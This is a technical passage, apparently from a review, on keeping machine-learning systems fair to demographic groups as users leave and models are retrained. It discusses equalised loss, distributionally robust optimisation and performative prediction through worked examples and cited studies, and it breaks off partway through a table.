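For cases where errors drive people away, Zhang and colleagues propose *equalised loss*, which requires L_A = L_B. Both groups then have the same retention rate, so the final ratio equals the ratio of arrivals. Equalised loss also stops retraining from favouring the larger group. When both losses equal L, the average loss, share_A × L + share_B × L, is also L because the shares sum to 1. The lender therefore looks for the lowest common loss regardless of how many people are in each group.

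Training a model to satisfy this criterion is hard, and Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023) point out in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* that the 2019 paper had no efficient algorithm for it. Standard training methods work well on convex problems, where a search can't get stuck in a poor solution. But the difference between two groups' losses may not be convex, even if each loss is. For example, x² and 2x² − x both curve upwards, but subtracting the second from the first gives x − x², which curves downwards.

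Khalili and colleagues avoid this problem by solving a series of convex problems. They cap one group's loss and train the model that is best for the other group under that cap. If the other group's loss is above the cap, they raise the cap, and otherwise they lower it. Each step halves the range in which the common loss can lie. They prove that this finds the best model with equal losses, assuming among other things that a model trained only for one group serves that group at least as well as it serves the other. This assumption can fail for a group that is hard to predict even with a model of its own.

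In practice people probably leave for several reasons at once, and the decisions may also affect how many newcomers arrive. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a general method for a developer who knows how each group's size responds to the decisions. The developer first finds the pairs of thresholds under which each group has a stable fixed point, meaning a size that stays constant and that the group returns to after a small disturbance. The developer then keeps the pairs that bring the ratio of the groups' sizes closest to the ratio of their arrivals, and uses those pairs as the fairness criterion. If the ratios can't be matched exactly, the developer can allow any pair within some tolerance.

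One of their examples is a lender whose customers stay if they get loans, while potential newcomers decide whether to apply according to how often the lender makes mistakes. If q is the share of potential newcomers who apply, each group settles at

```
N* = arrivals × q / (1 − r)
```

so the lender has to equalise q / (1 − r). In the running example, let q be one minus the loss and r the selection rate. Group A settles at 100 × 0.85 / 0.55, or about 155 people. Group B settles at 175 under equal opportunity and 118 under demographic parity, so neither criterion keeps the groups even. If group B's false positive rate stays at half its true positive rate between these two points, the lender can reach 155 by accepting about 74% of group B's qualified people and 37% of its unqualified people. It would then select 56% of group B and 45% of group A. None of the standard criteria would lead it to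 those thresholds.

The method can work only as well as the developer understands why people join and leave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers often don't know this. They leave the problem of measuring it to future work.

### Arrivals as the standard of comparison

A ratio of groups counts as fair under both equalised loss and the general method if it matches the ratio of arrivals. This is reasonable if arrivals reflect how many people in each group could use the product, but less so if people tend to join a product that others like them already use.

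De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round a member of the first group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and a member of the second a 50% chance. Users who receive nothing leave, and new ones replace them immediately. The chance that a newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. The first group's expected share then follows

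```
next share = share × (0.9 + 0.1 × share)
```

and falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' basic model, no constant stream of newcomers supports the smaller group, so its share keeps heading towards zero.

If the platform gave both groups a 45% chance, they would leave at the same rate, and their shares would stay at whatever level they had already reached. A platform that acted when the first group was down to 10% would keep it at 10%. To raise that group's share, the platform would have to serve it better than the other group for a time, which would violate equalised loss.

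Another example from De Pasquale and colleagues complicates the advice to equalise the cause of departure. Three creators supply content to a platform, and creators tend to leave if they get less than 10% of recommendations. The first appeals to two groups of 100 users each, the second to a group of 10, and the third to almost no one. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the second creator gets 10 of 210 recommendations, or about 5%, and probably leaves. The group of 10 then gets content it values at 0.2 instead of 0.9.

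Since low exposure drives creators away, the platform could guarantee each one a minimum of exposure. This keeps the second creator, but it also makes the platform promote the third, whose content hardly anyone wants. A minimum that depends on how many users would like a creator's work keeps the second and lets the third leave. De Pasquale and colleagues note that the third creator might still be worth keeping if no one else represents some viewpoint. They conclude that the best definition of fairness depends on how users and creators behave, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' view. But their example also shows that a platform has to decide which departures to prevent, and that it can't decide this only from knowing why people leave.

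### Experiments on simulated people and census records

Zhang and colleagues first tested their results on simulated scores. In one group, unqualified people had an average score of about 4 and qualified people about 20. In the other, the averages were 8 and 27, and the scores of unqualified people were less spread out, so a threshold separated qualified from unqualified people better. Retention was one minus the loss. Under equal opportunity, demographic parity and a common threshold, the group with the clearer scores came to make up most of the users, often even when the other group had more arrivals. In some runs, a group with three times as many arrivals ended up in the minority. Under equalised loss, each group's final share of users matched its share of arrivals in every case.

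The results are so extreme partly because the simulated scores separate qualified from unqualified people unusually well. Few people leave, so small differences in retention have a large effect on the groups' sizes. Zhang and colleagues also varied the spread of unqualified people's scores in the better-predicted group. When the spread was wider, these scores overlapped more with qualified people's scores, and the group's loss rose and its retention fell.

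They then tried other reasons for leaving. When departures depended on the same error rate that their version of equal opportunity equalises, equal opportunity did better at keeping the groups in proportion. When qualified people left because of wrongful rejections and unqualified people because of wrongful acceptances, none of the four criteria kept the groups in proportion. They didn't test equalised odds, which seems the natural choice here because it equalises both error rates. It would keep the groups in proportion if the same share of each group's newcomers were qualified. Otherwise, if qualified and unqualified people left at different rates, the group with the larger share of faster-leaving newcomers would still end up smaller.

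In these runs the lender knew the true distribution of scores. In another simulation it had to estimate the distribution from the people who remained, and errors discouraged newcomers too. The gap between the groups grew wider than in the earlier runs, because the lender had fewer and fewer examples from the shrinking group and its decisions for that group got worse.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the Adult data set of census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They split the data in three ways: white and non-white people, women and men, and people from the US and from elsewhere. Since the records don't show anyone leaving, they added the same retention rule as in the simulation and gave both groups equal arrivals. The groups' shares again moved steadily in one direction, though much less than in the simulation, and stayed between roughly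 40% and 65% over 40 rounds.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published Zhang and colleagues' paper along with its reviews, which show that the reviewers disagreed about its value. One asked why there would be any dynamics at all in the Adult data, which is a fair objection. The experiment shows that a classifier trained on real features produces different losses for different groups, and that these losses would lead to uneven groups if people left as the model assumes. It provides no evidence that people do leave this way.

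The same reviewer argued that the result was already implicit in Hashimoto and colleagues, who had given conditions under which a balanced population is unstable when a developer trains for the lowest average loss. But Hashimoto and colleagues impose no fairness criterion and use one model for everyone, so their work doesn't show whether adding equal opportunity would avoid the problem. The reviewer accepted that the main contribution was to show that static criteria don't always help. Another reviewer considered this an important point that research on static criteria often overlooks, and praised the idea of matching the criterion to what keeps users.

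The first of these reviewers also doubted that the theory was informative about models with many features. The first two theorems hold for any number of features but don't establish how often the monotonicity condition holds in practice, and the later theorems cover only a single score. Khalili and colleagues' algorithm has since made it possible to equalise losses when training models with many features, but it doesn't show how users would respond.

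Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on real behaviour in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, using data from a large Japanese dating platform. They counted a user who logged in during February 2025 as retained if they logged in again in March. Users with few matches were much more likely to leave, and the first few matches made the most difference. From 60,000 records, they estimated how retention depends on the number of matches for five clusters of men and five of women. They then used these retention curves to simulate recommendations among 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

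They compared several ways of ranking recommendations, including a fairness method that gives users exposure in proportion to how likely others are to match with them, and their own method, which recommends the people for whom a match would most increase the chance of staying. Their method retained the most users. The fairness method retained fewer than a system that simply maximised the number of matches. In a separate test on synthetic data, the fairness method spread matches among users in much the same way as an ideal version of their own method, but often gave them to people who needed fewer, at the expense of people who needed more.

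This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that a fairness criterion can miss what makes people stay. It only partly answers the reviewer, because the retention curves are real but the rounds of recommendation are simulated, and Kishimoto and colleagues study individuals and clusters of similar users, not demographic groups. Their method also has a different goal, which is to maximise the total number of people who stay. It would therefore give few matches to people whose decision to stay hardly depends on how many they get, even if those people all belonged to one group.

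### Equal groups at a lower level

A third reviewer asked Zhang and colleagues what would prevent both groups from becoming very small while their ratio stayed even. Equalising the losses doesn't prevent this. In the running example, group B's loss can't go below 0.30, because an 80% target is already the best one for that group. To equalise the losses, the lender has to raise group A's loss from 0.15 to 0.30. It could do this by rejecting 60% of group A's qualified people and all of its unqualified people.

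| Rule, if errors drive people away | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, 80% target | 667 | 333 |
| Equal opportunity after retraining, 90% target | 833 | 294 |
| Equalised loss | 333 | 333 |

Group B is no larger than it was under equal opportunity with the original thresholds. Compared with the outcome when the lender retrained, group B gains 39 people and group A loses 500. The decisions would also fail most other tests, since the lender now accepts 40% of qualified people in group A and 80% in group B. If the lender had misjudged the cause and people were leaving because of rejections, the same decisions would leave group A with 125 people and group B with 250.

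The *levelling-down objection* in philosophy is that less inequality is no improvement if it comes only from making the better-off worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies this to fairness measures in general and finds that many of them lower performance for the best-served group, or for everyone. The paper also finds that researchers in the field don't usually do the measurement and analysis needed to justify the lower performance.

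A similar problem has occurred in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery to reduce differences between the groups that see its ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments with real ads in which the new system reduced these differences by the settlement's measure. It also raised costs for advertisers, and as a result fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures didn't require total views to stay the same.

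As a remedy, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a floor for each group, set at what the group would have received without any fairness requirement, so that the better-off group can't lose out. In the running example, this would rule out equalised loss. Without a fairness requirement, the lender would choose the best threshold for each group, with losses of 0.12 for group A and 0.30 for group B, and it can't lower group B's loss any further with the score it has. It would need a better score for group B to bring the two losses closer without harming group A.

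Another remedy is to help whichever group is worse off, without comparing the groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares the two approaches in a lending model where decisions change people's scores but no one leaves. A lender that equalises the cost of rejection across groups may lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, whereas one that minimises the cost to the worst-off group never lowers any group's rate.

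The corresponding rule for losses is a cap. Khalili and colleagues discuss one called *bounded group loss*, which requires every group's loss to stay below a fixed value. It is easier to train for than equalised loss because the training problem stays convex if the losses are convex. With a cap of 0.30, the lender in the example could keep 833 people from group A and 333 from group B. Group B would be as large as under equalised loss, and retraining could no longer shrink it to 294, but it would make up only 29% of all customers.

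## Protecting the worst-served group at every retraining

A lender can cap each group's loss only if it knows which group each customer belongs to. The developer of a speech recogniser usually doesn't ask users about their accents, and may not know which accents the model handles badly. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a training method that protects the worst-served group without any record of who is in it. All the developer needs to know about the groups is a lower limit on the smallest one's share of users.

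### Accuracy as a good to be distributed

Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource that a developer divides among users. On this view, training to minimise average loss is utilitarian, because it seeks the best total regardless of who gets what. They instead follow the philosopher John Rawls, whose *difference principle* they define as maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. Rawls argued that such an arrangement is stable as well as fair, because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. In a product, minority users who get decent service consent by staying, so the developer keeps receiving their data.

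If L_1 to L_K are the losses of K groups, the two objectives are

```
average-loss training:   minimise  share_1 × L_1 + ... + share_K × L_K
difference principle:    minimise  the largest of L_1, ..., L_K
```

The second line contains no shares, so a group doesn't lose protection by shrinking.

The difference principle also allows inequality. In the earlier example, equalised loss forced the lender to raise group A's loss to 0.30, whereas the difference principle lets the lender leave it at 0.12. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) adopts the same goal and counts this as an advantage in fields such as health care, where it is often unreasonable to accept worse predictions for the people a model serves well. But the term "Rawlsian" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*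 (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as minimising the variance of the groups' utilities, which is much closer to equalised loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues set aside equalised odds and disparate impact because both require group labels and were designed for classification. A speech recogniser produces text and doesn't accept or reject anyone, so it has no "qualified" users and no true positive rate to equalise, but it does have a loss for every user.

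Demographic labels are often missing even where the standard criteria make sense. Lahoti and colleagues note that US rules generally forbid creditors from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance. According to Wang and colleagues, only 14% of teenage users on Meta share complete profiles.

### How a balanced population tips over

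Zhang and colleagues proved that two groups with equal retention at the start stay equal. Their result assumes exact numbers, but real populations fluctuate. Hashimoto and colleagues asked whether a balanced population recovers from a small disturbance.

In a simulated example, a classifier uses a straight line to sort people from two equal-sized groups into two classes. One horizontal line works well for both groups, but each group's own best line is right for only half of the other group. A thousand people from each group arrive every round, and retention is one minus the error rate. At first, average-loss training finds the horizontal line. Then one group becomes slightly smaller by chance, the next line tilts towards the larger group, and more of the smaller group's members leave. After 500 rounds, hardly anyone from the smaller group remains.

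A small disturbance to a fixed point has two effects. Some of the extra people in the larger group leave, which reduces the disturbance. But the developer also retrains on the altered mix, which lowers the larger group's loss and helps it keep its members. The fixed point is unstable if the second effect is strong enough. For K groups of equal size with equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues show that this happens when

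```
M  >  K × (1 − r) / s
```

Here r is the retention rate and s is how steeply retention falls as loss rises. M measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses after retraining. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which for a model with a single parameter equals the sum of the squared slopes of the groups' losses, divided by the curvature of the average loss.

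The earlier toy example, with groups at −1 and +1 and squared distance as the loss, has one parameter. When the groups are the same size, the best value for it is 0, and everyone's loss is 1. At 0, the slopes of the two losses are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so M = (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. (The paper gives the curvature as 1/2, which is the inverse.) If retention is exp(−loss), then r and s are both about 0.368, and the threshold is 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4. M is above this threshold, so the fair state is unstable.

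With 100 arrivals per group each round, both groups settle at 158 people. If the group at −1 becomes 1% larger and the other 1% smaller, the retrained model moves to −0.01. The larger group's loss falls to 0.98, its retention rises from 36.8% to 37.5%, and in the next round it is 1.1% above 158. That excess would have shrunk to 0.4% without retraining, but retraining every round makes it double about every seven rounds while it is small.

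Eventually the model's number approaches −1. The larger group's loss is then almost zero, while the smaller group's loss is 4. The smaller group keeps only 2% of its members, so nearly all of its current users have just arrived. Meanwhile, the average loss over all users falls from 1 in the balanced state to 0.36 once the larger group makes up 90% of users. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* makes the same point about disparity amplification in general, that overall accuracy can rise because the worst-served people make up a shrinking share of users.

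A product that people abandon more readily can be more stable. If retention is exp(−2 × loss), 14% of users stay in the balanced state and the threshold rises to 6.4, above 4. Most users are new each round, and newcomers arrive in equal numbers from each group, so an imbalance doesn't last long enough to grow.

Some models are unstable under any retention function. If loss is the plain distance instead of the squared distance, the best number is the median. When the groups are equal in size, any number from −1 to +1 is equally good, but if one group gains a single extra member, the median jumps to that group's value. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude from this case that the developer should change the training objective.

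### Training for the worst case without group labels

The replacement is *distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO, which means training for the worst case over all reweightings of the data within a set distance. Give every user a weight w, with an average of 1. In average-loss training everyone's weight is 1. To calculate the loss of a group that makes up 20% of users, one would give each member a weight of 5 and everyone else 0. A developer who doesn't know which 20% belong to the group can consider all reweightings that are about as extreme as this, and train for the worst of them:

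```
distance  =  average of (w − 1)²
DRO loss  =  largest weighted average loss among all w with distance ≤ radius
```

This distance is called the chi-squared divergence, and the set of permitted reweightings is a chi-squared ball. Hashimoto and colleagues set its radius at (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share, which gives 16 for a 20% group and 81 for a 10% group. Picking out a group with share α never requires a weight w above 1/α. For a minority, (w − 1)² therefore never exceeds the radius, and neither does its average, which is the divergence. The ball thus contains a reweighting for every group of at least that size, so no such group can have a loss above the DRO loss. Reducing the DRO loss lowers that limit for all of them.

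This radius is larger than necessary. For the 20% group with weights of 5 and 0, the distance is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4, and in general it is at most 1/α − 1. A ball of radius 16 contains any set of users that makes up at least 1/17 (about 6%) of the total, so a developer who follows the formula to protect a 20% group is also training for the worst-served 6%. With a radius of 81, the developer is training for the worst-served 1.2%.

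Searching through all the reweightings would be slow, but there is an equivalent formula, the *dual*, that avoids it:

```
DRO loss = smallest value, over all cut-offs η, of
           η + C × √( average of (loss − η)², counting only losses above η )

C = √( 1 + (1/α − 1)² )
```

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives this constant. Hashimoto and colleagues include an extra factor of 2 before the square, so their bound is valid but looser. In practice C matters little, because for any given cut-off the best model is the one with the smallest average squared excess. With a cut-off of 1, a user with a loss of 0.9 contributes 0, one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25, and one with a loss of 3 contributes 4. The developer can train this model with ordinary gradient-based methods. If the losses are convex, a simple search finds the best cut-off. Otherwise, the developer treats it as a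 setting to tune.

In the toy example with 80% of people at −1 and 20% at +1, average-loss training set the model to −0.6, which gave a loss of 0.16 for the majority and 2.56 for the minority. DRO with a radius of 16 sets it to 0, so everyone's loss is 1. The average loss rises from 0.64 to 1, but the model no longer depends on the groups' shares as long as each has at least 6% of users. Within that range, a disturbance to the shares can't move the model, so the groups return to the ratio in which new users arrive.

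### Keeping a group above its minimum share

DRO protects a group only while its share is at least α. If too many members leave, the group could drop below that share and lose the guarantee. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore work out when a group stays above the minimum for another round. Its current share and its share of arrivals must both be above α. The total number of users must be no larger than it would be if every group had the highest possible retention rate, r_max. The group's loss must then be low enough that

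```
group's retention  ≥  1 − (1 − r_max) × (group's share of arrivals / α)
```

Minority speakers are 20% of the speech recogniser's arrivals, and the highest retention rate is 80%. To keep them above 15% of users, the developer has to retain at least 1 − 0.2 × (0.20 / 0.15), or 73.3%, of them each round. In the original example, the developer retained 74% of them, and their share of users levelled off at about 16%.

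The condition is stricter for products that people rarely leave. If the highest retention rate is 98%, the minority's has to be at least 97.3%, which allows a gap of less than one point instead of almost seven. The guarantee also requires that some model can serve the group well enough. If the lowest achievable loss is too high, DRO can't keep the group above its minimum.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify. To check it, a developer would need each group's arrivals and retention, which the method is supposed to do without. The smallest group's share is easier to estimate. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) suggest a survey that asks people whether they belong to a group and has each person secretly flip a coin before answering. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and let the second flip decide their answer.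 If 35% say they belong, the true share is about 2 × 0.35 − 0.5, or 20%, and nobody has revealed their own membership. This works only for groups the developer thinks to ask about.

### A simulation and an autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues ran their straight-line example again with DRO, assuming that every group made up at least 20% of the data. Under average-loss training, the shrinking group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, but under DRO it stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority was 1% of the data, far below the assumed share, its accuracy was 75%. In a separate simulation with three groups, average-loss training always ended with one group dominating, whereas the only stable state under DRO was an equal split.

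They then tested autocomplete software on people. They trained simple models that predict each word from the one before on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. The share of African-American English was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%. Using two training methods on each mix gave them ten systems to compare.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard, with suggestions from one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Fifty workers tried each combination of system and dialect, which gave 1,000 responses.

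With DRO, retention for the minority dialect rose from 70% to 85%, and median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. If arrivals are constant, the higher retention would double the minority's eventual size, because the share who leave each round falls from 30% to 15%.

Nobody left during the study. Running a live service would have been too expensive, so Hashimoto and colleagues treated the yes-or-no answers as retention rates, estimated the rates for other mixes of tweets by interpolation, and calculated how the groups would grow or shrink. They also assigned each worker a dialect. Someone who retypes ten tweets in African-American English for pay may not speak it, and may react differently from someone whose own messages the software keeps getting wrong. The study shows that DRO improved suggestions for the minority dialect enough for people to notice,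 but it is much weaker evidence of how many real users would have stayed.

The workers' comments also showed that the training loss did not match what people valued. Satisfaction with the minority dialect under DRO was unexpectedly high, apparently because people cared more about suggestions for slang than for common words. A developer who protects the group with the highest loss may therefore not be protecting the group most likely to leave.

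### When the worst-served users are errors in the data

Some of the highest losses in any data set come from records that are wrong. If a clerk recorded a repaid loan as a default, a good model will have a high loss on that record, and DRO will give it extra weight. Methods from classical robust statistics would instead discard such extreme cases. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem but left open whether a method could be fair to unknown groups and still resist bad data.

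Zhai and colleagues found that the problem was serious on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-served group, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. When they removed the 1,000 records with the highest losses, out of 5,049, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

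This doesn't prove that the 1,000 records were errors. Some may have belonged to people the model served badly, whom DRO is meant to help. *Contextures* (2025), which discusses the same COMPAS experiments, acknowledges that high-loss samples are not necessarily outliers. The test with reversed labels is more convincing because the errors in it were known.

To fix this, Zhai and colleagues drop the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each training step and apply DRO to the rest. They compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs) and CivilComments (recognising toxic online comments). Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy for the worst-served group.

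| Data set | Average-loss training | DRO | DRO without the highest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 67.9% / 67.3% | 69.6% / 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 82.2% / 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

DRO helped most on CelebA, where average-loss training had left one group at 54%. On COMPAS the groups were already within half a point, so there was little to gain. Dropping data also puts small groups at risk. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data. The best fraction to drop was 0.5%, but a developer who dropped 1% could in principle discard the whole group.

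Lahoti and colleagues try to distinguish badly served groups from wrong labels by training a second model to predict, from people's features and labels, where the first model makes mistakes. They give more weight to people in those regions. The second model can find a group whose members share some features, but not wrong labels scattered at random.

Lahoti and colleagues compared their method with DRO using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. DRO lowered the worst-served group's AUC on all three data sets: from 0.867 to 0.843 on the Adult census records, from 0.790 to 0.638 on law school data, and from 0.674 to 0.572 on COMPAS. Their method raised it to 0.881 and 0.798 on the first two but lowered it to 0.658 on COMPAS, perhaps because the groups were harder to identify there. A simple model could predict race from the other COMPAS data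 only 61% of the time, compared with at least 90% on the other two data sets. When they added wrong labels to the Adult data and assumed a smallest group share of 20%, the two methods did about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO's performance dropped sharply.

### When the bound is too loose

Even with perfect data, the DRO loss can be far above the loss of any real group. The speech recogniser makes errors 21.2% of the time on average. A reweighting that counts only the errors is at a distance of 1 / 0.212 − 1, or about 3.7, from the original data, well within the radius of 16 for a 20% group. If the loss is the error rate, the DRO loss is therefore 100%, and the developer learns nothing about the minority's actual error rate. The bound is tight when people in the same group have similar losses, and loose when losses vary more within groups than between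 them. Hashimoto and colleagues trained on a smoother loss, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

Li and colleagues compared methods that are given only the smallest group's share, on four data sets where that share was between 2.7% and 9.5%. DRO usually did worst. On the law school data, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 56%, while their own method reached 77%. They attribute this to DRO's large radius, which is about 1,260 for a share of 2.7%, although 36 would be enough to contain the group. With a radius that large, training can concentrate on less than 0.1% of the records. Their method identifies people whose loss falls when the model gets better for the worst-served fraction as a whole, so an isolated high loss counts for less.

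DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 46% in Li and colleagues' test and 68% in Zhai and colleagues'. The tasks and groups differ somewhat, but the choice of radius probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues used the true smallest share, 7.2%, which gives a radius of about 165. Zhai and colleagues tried several values and got the best result by assuming a smallest share of 30%, which gives a radius of about 5.4. Their true smallest share, 0.8%, would have given a radius of roughly 15,000. DRO seems to work much better with a radius far smaller than its guarantee requires.

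Zhai and colleagues needed group labels to find that better setting. They chose the final model by its accuracy for the worst-served group in a separate labelled sample, and none of the strategies they tried without group labels was satisfactory. Researchers are still working on this problem in 2026. *ProME* (2026) addresses how to train and choose a model without group labels, since labels for a large data set can be too expensive to collect. *Grad2Fair* (2026) describes helping the worst-off group as one of the main approaches to fairness without demographic data.

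Developers who have group labels can use Group DRO, which trains a model to minimise the largest group loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it for medical predictions, grouping patients by which combination of tests they had. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO often improves results for the worst-served group on new data, but that a low training loss doesn't guarantee this.

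Almost all of this research measures accuracy on fixed data sets. Of the roughly 30 methods for fairness with missing demographic data that Wang and colleagues list, only Hashimoto and colleagues' DRO was evaluated on user retention. The poor results above are good evidence against using DRO with its prescribed radius in a single round of training, but they don't show whether a better-tuned version, or one of its successors, would keep more minority users over many rounds. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) combines DRO with performative prediction.

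### Objections to the goal

Hashimoto and colleagues say that by borrowing Rawls's arguments they also inherit the criticisms of them, and they don't try to settle that debate. One criticism is that the difference principle is extremely averse to risk. Suppose a developer can choose between two recognisers. The first has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the second has 29% for both. The difference principle favours the second. With 160 majority and 40 minority speakers arriving each round, and retention equal to one minus the error rate, the groups end up as follows:

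| | Majority users | Minority users |
|---|---|---|
| First recogniser (10% and 30%) | 1,600 | 133 |
| Second recogniser (29% and 29%) | 552 | 138 |

The minority gains five users and the majority loses more than a thousand. This isn't levelling down, since the minority does benefit, but few people would think its gain justifies the majority's loss. The result also weakens the argument from stability, which is only about whether the minority will stay. Majority users can leave too, so the arrangement has to be acceptable to them as well.

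The economist John Harsanyi defended an alternative, utilitarianism with diminishing returns, in which everyone counts but a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. Adding up squared losses is one way to do this, and it favours the first recogniser. With a cut-off of zero, the DRO formula is an average of squared losses. As the developer raises the cut-off, fewer people count and the method moves closer to Rawls's view. Choosing the cut-off is therefore partly a choice between Harsanyi's view and Rawls's, although a developer may think of it as a technical setting.

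A third criticism, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to the philosopher J. J. Altham, is that the worst-off group is an abstraction and may not match any actual demographic group or individual. This is particularly relevant to DRO, which protects whichever users have the highest losses. Wang and colleagues warn that these may be mostly misclassified cases with little else in common. This may be acceptable for a speech recogniser, since anyone whose speech it repeatedly gets wrong has a reason to leave. But in lending or university admissions, people usually want to know about particular groups that have historically faced discrimination, so Hashimoto and colleagues describe their method as unsuitable for loans, admissions and predictions of criminality.

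Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, object that DRO changes the training objective without making the fairness target explicit, which may make it hard to justify to the people affected. A company can tell a regulator that it accepts 80% of qualified applicants from every group, but with DRO it can say only that it trained for the worst reweighting within a certain distance, which doesn't show whether any particular group is better off. Raab and colleagues prefer a stated target such as equal participation rates. But a company can only check such a target if it knows who belongs to which group, and Hashimoto and colleagues designed DRO for companies that lack this information. Lahoti and colleagues admit that developers using their method also can't easily find out whether it has worked without demographic data.

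## Putting the constraint on the population that the model produces

With DRO, a developer changes how a model is trained and accepts whatever mix of users follows. A developer could instead choose a target population, such as one in which the same share of each group uses the product, and then look for a model that produces it. This is harder than training on fixed data because it depends on how people will respond to a model that nobody has used yet.

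### A population that depends on the model

Perdomo and colleagues proposed *performative prediction*, in which the data depend on the model, in 2020. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results from deploying it. There are two ways for a model to be good in this setting:

```
stable:    θ has the lowest loss on D(θ), the population it has produced
optimal:   θ has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own population
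```

A developer who retrains on the latest data until the model stops changing has found a stable model, but finding an optimal one requires comparing the populations that different models would produce, before those populations exist. Later work also allows the next population to depend on the current one, which matters for group sizes because most of next month's users are already users today.

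Neither definition mentions fairness. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example with two groups. Everyone in group A has the value 1 and everyone in group B has the value 0. As in Hashimoto and colleagues' toy example, the model is a single number and the loss is squared distance, so average-loss training sets it to the mean, which here equals group A's share. Group A starts with 70% of users, and after each round

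```
A's next share = A's share + 0.1 × (B's loss − A's loss)
```

| Round | Group A's share | Model | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

Group A's lead over an even split grows by a fifth every round, and after six rounds group B is gone. The final model is stable, and it is also optimal because the average loss is zero. A developer who looked only at the loss would have no reason to prefer another outcome, so anyone who wants to keep both groups has to add that as a separate condition.

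### A cap on the gap in participation

Raab and colleagues add such a condition. In their model each group has a fixed number of potential users, and its *participation rate* is the share of them who use the service. The rate depends on the group's current loss. If ℓ is a group's loss and R its participation rate, the firm's problem with k groups is

```
minimise     ℓ_1 × R_1 + ... + ℓ_k × R_k
subject to   variance of R_1, ..., R_k  ≤  ε
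where        R_g = f_g(ℓ_g), which falls as ℓ_g rises
```

If losses were positive, the firm could minimize its total loss by driving everyone away, so Raab and colleagues make every loss zero or negative. In their experiments, a group's loss is the negative of its accuracy, so the firm gains from every person it serves correctly. This restricts the model to firms that want users and excludes a lender that would rather lose an expensive group.

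When both groups respond to loss in the same way, a cap of zero requires equal losses, because participation is equal only when losses are. The two conditions differ when one group leaves more readily. Suppose each percentage point of error keeps away 1% of group A's potential users and 2% of group B's. If both groups face a 20% error rate, 80% of group A and 60% of group B take part. To bring both to 72%, the firm would need error rates of 28% for group A and 14% for group B. A developer who equalised losses could not detect the gap in participation without measuring it.

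Variance counts each group once, whatever its size, so a small group keeps its influence. But a cap on variance limits the gap between groups less tightly when there are many of them. Two groups with rates of 90% and 60% have a variance of 0.0225. Nine groups at 90% and a tenth at 40% have the same variance, so a cap that allows a 30-point gap between two groups allows a 50-point gap when there are ten.

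### What goes wrong when the developer treats the population as fixed

Raab and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firm that can choose any pair of accuracies, one for each of two groups, whose squares add up to at most 1. Participation rises steeply with accuracy, from about 3% of a group at 45% accuracy to about 97% at 80%. Suppose each group has 1,000 potential users and the firm starts with accuracies of 75% and 66%. Each time it retrains, it picks the best accuracies for its current users.

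| | Accuracy, groups 1 and 2 | Users, groups 1 and 2 | People served correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
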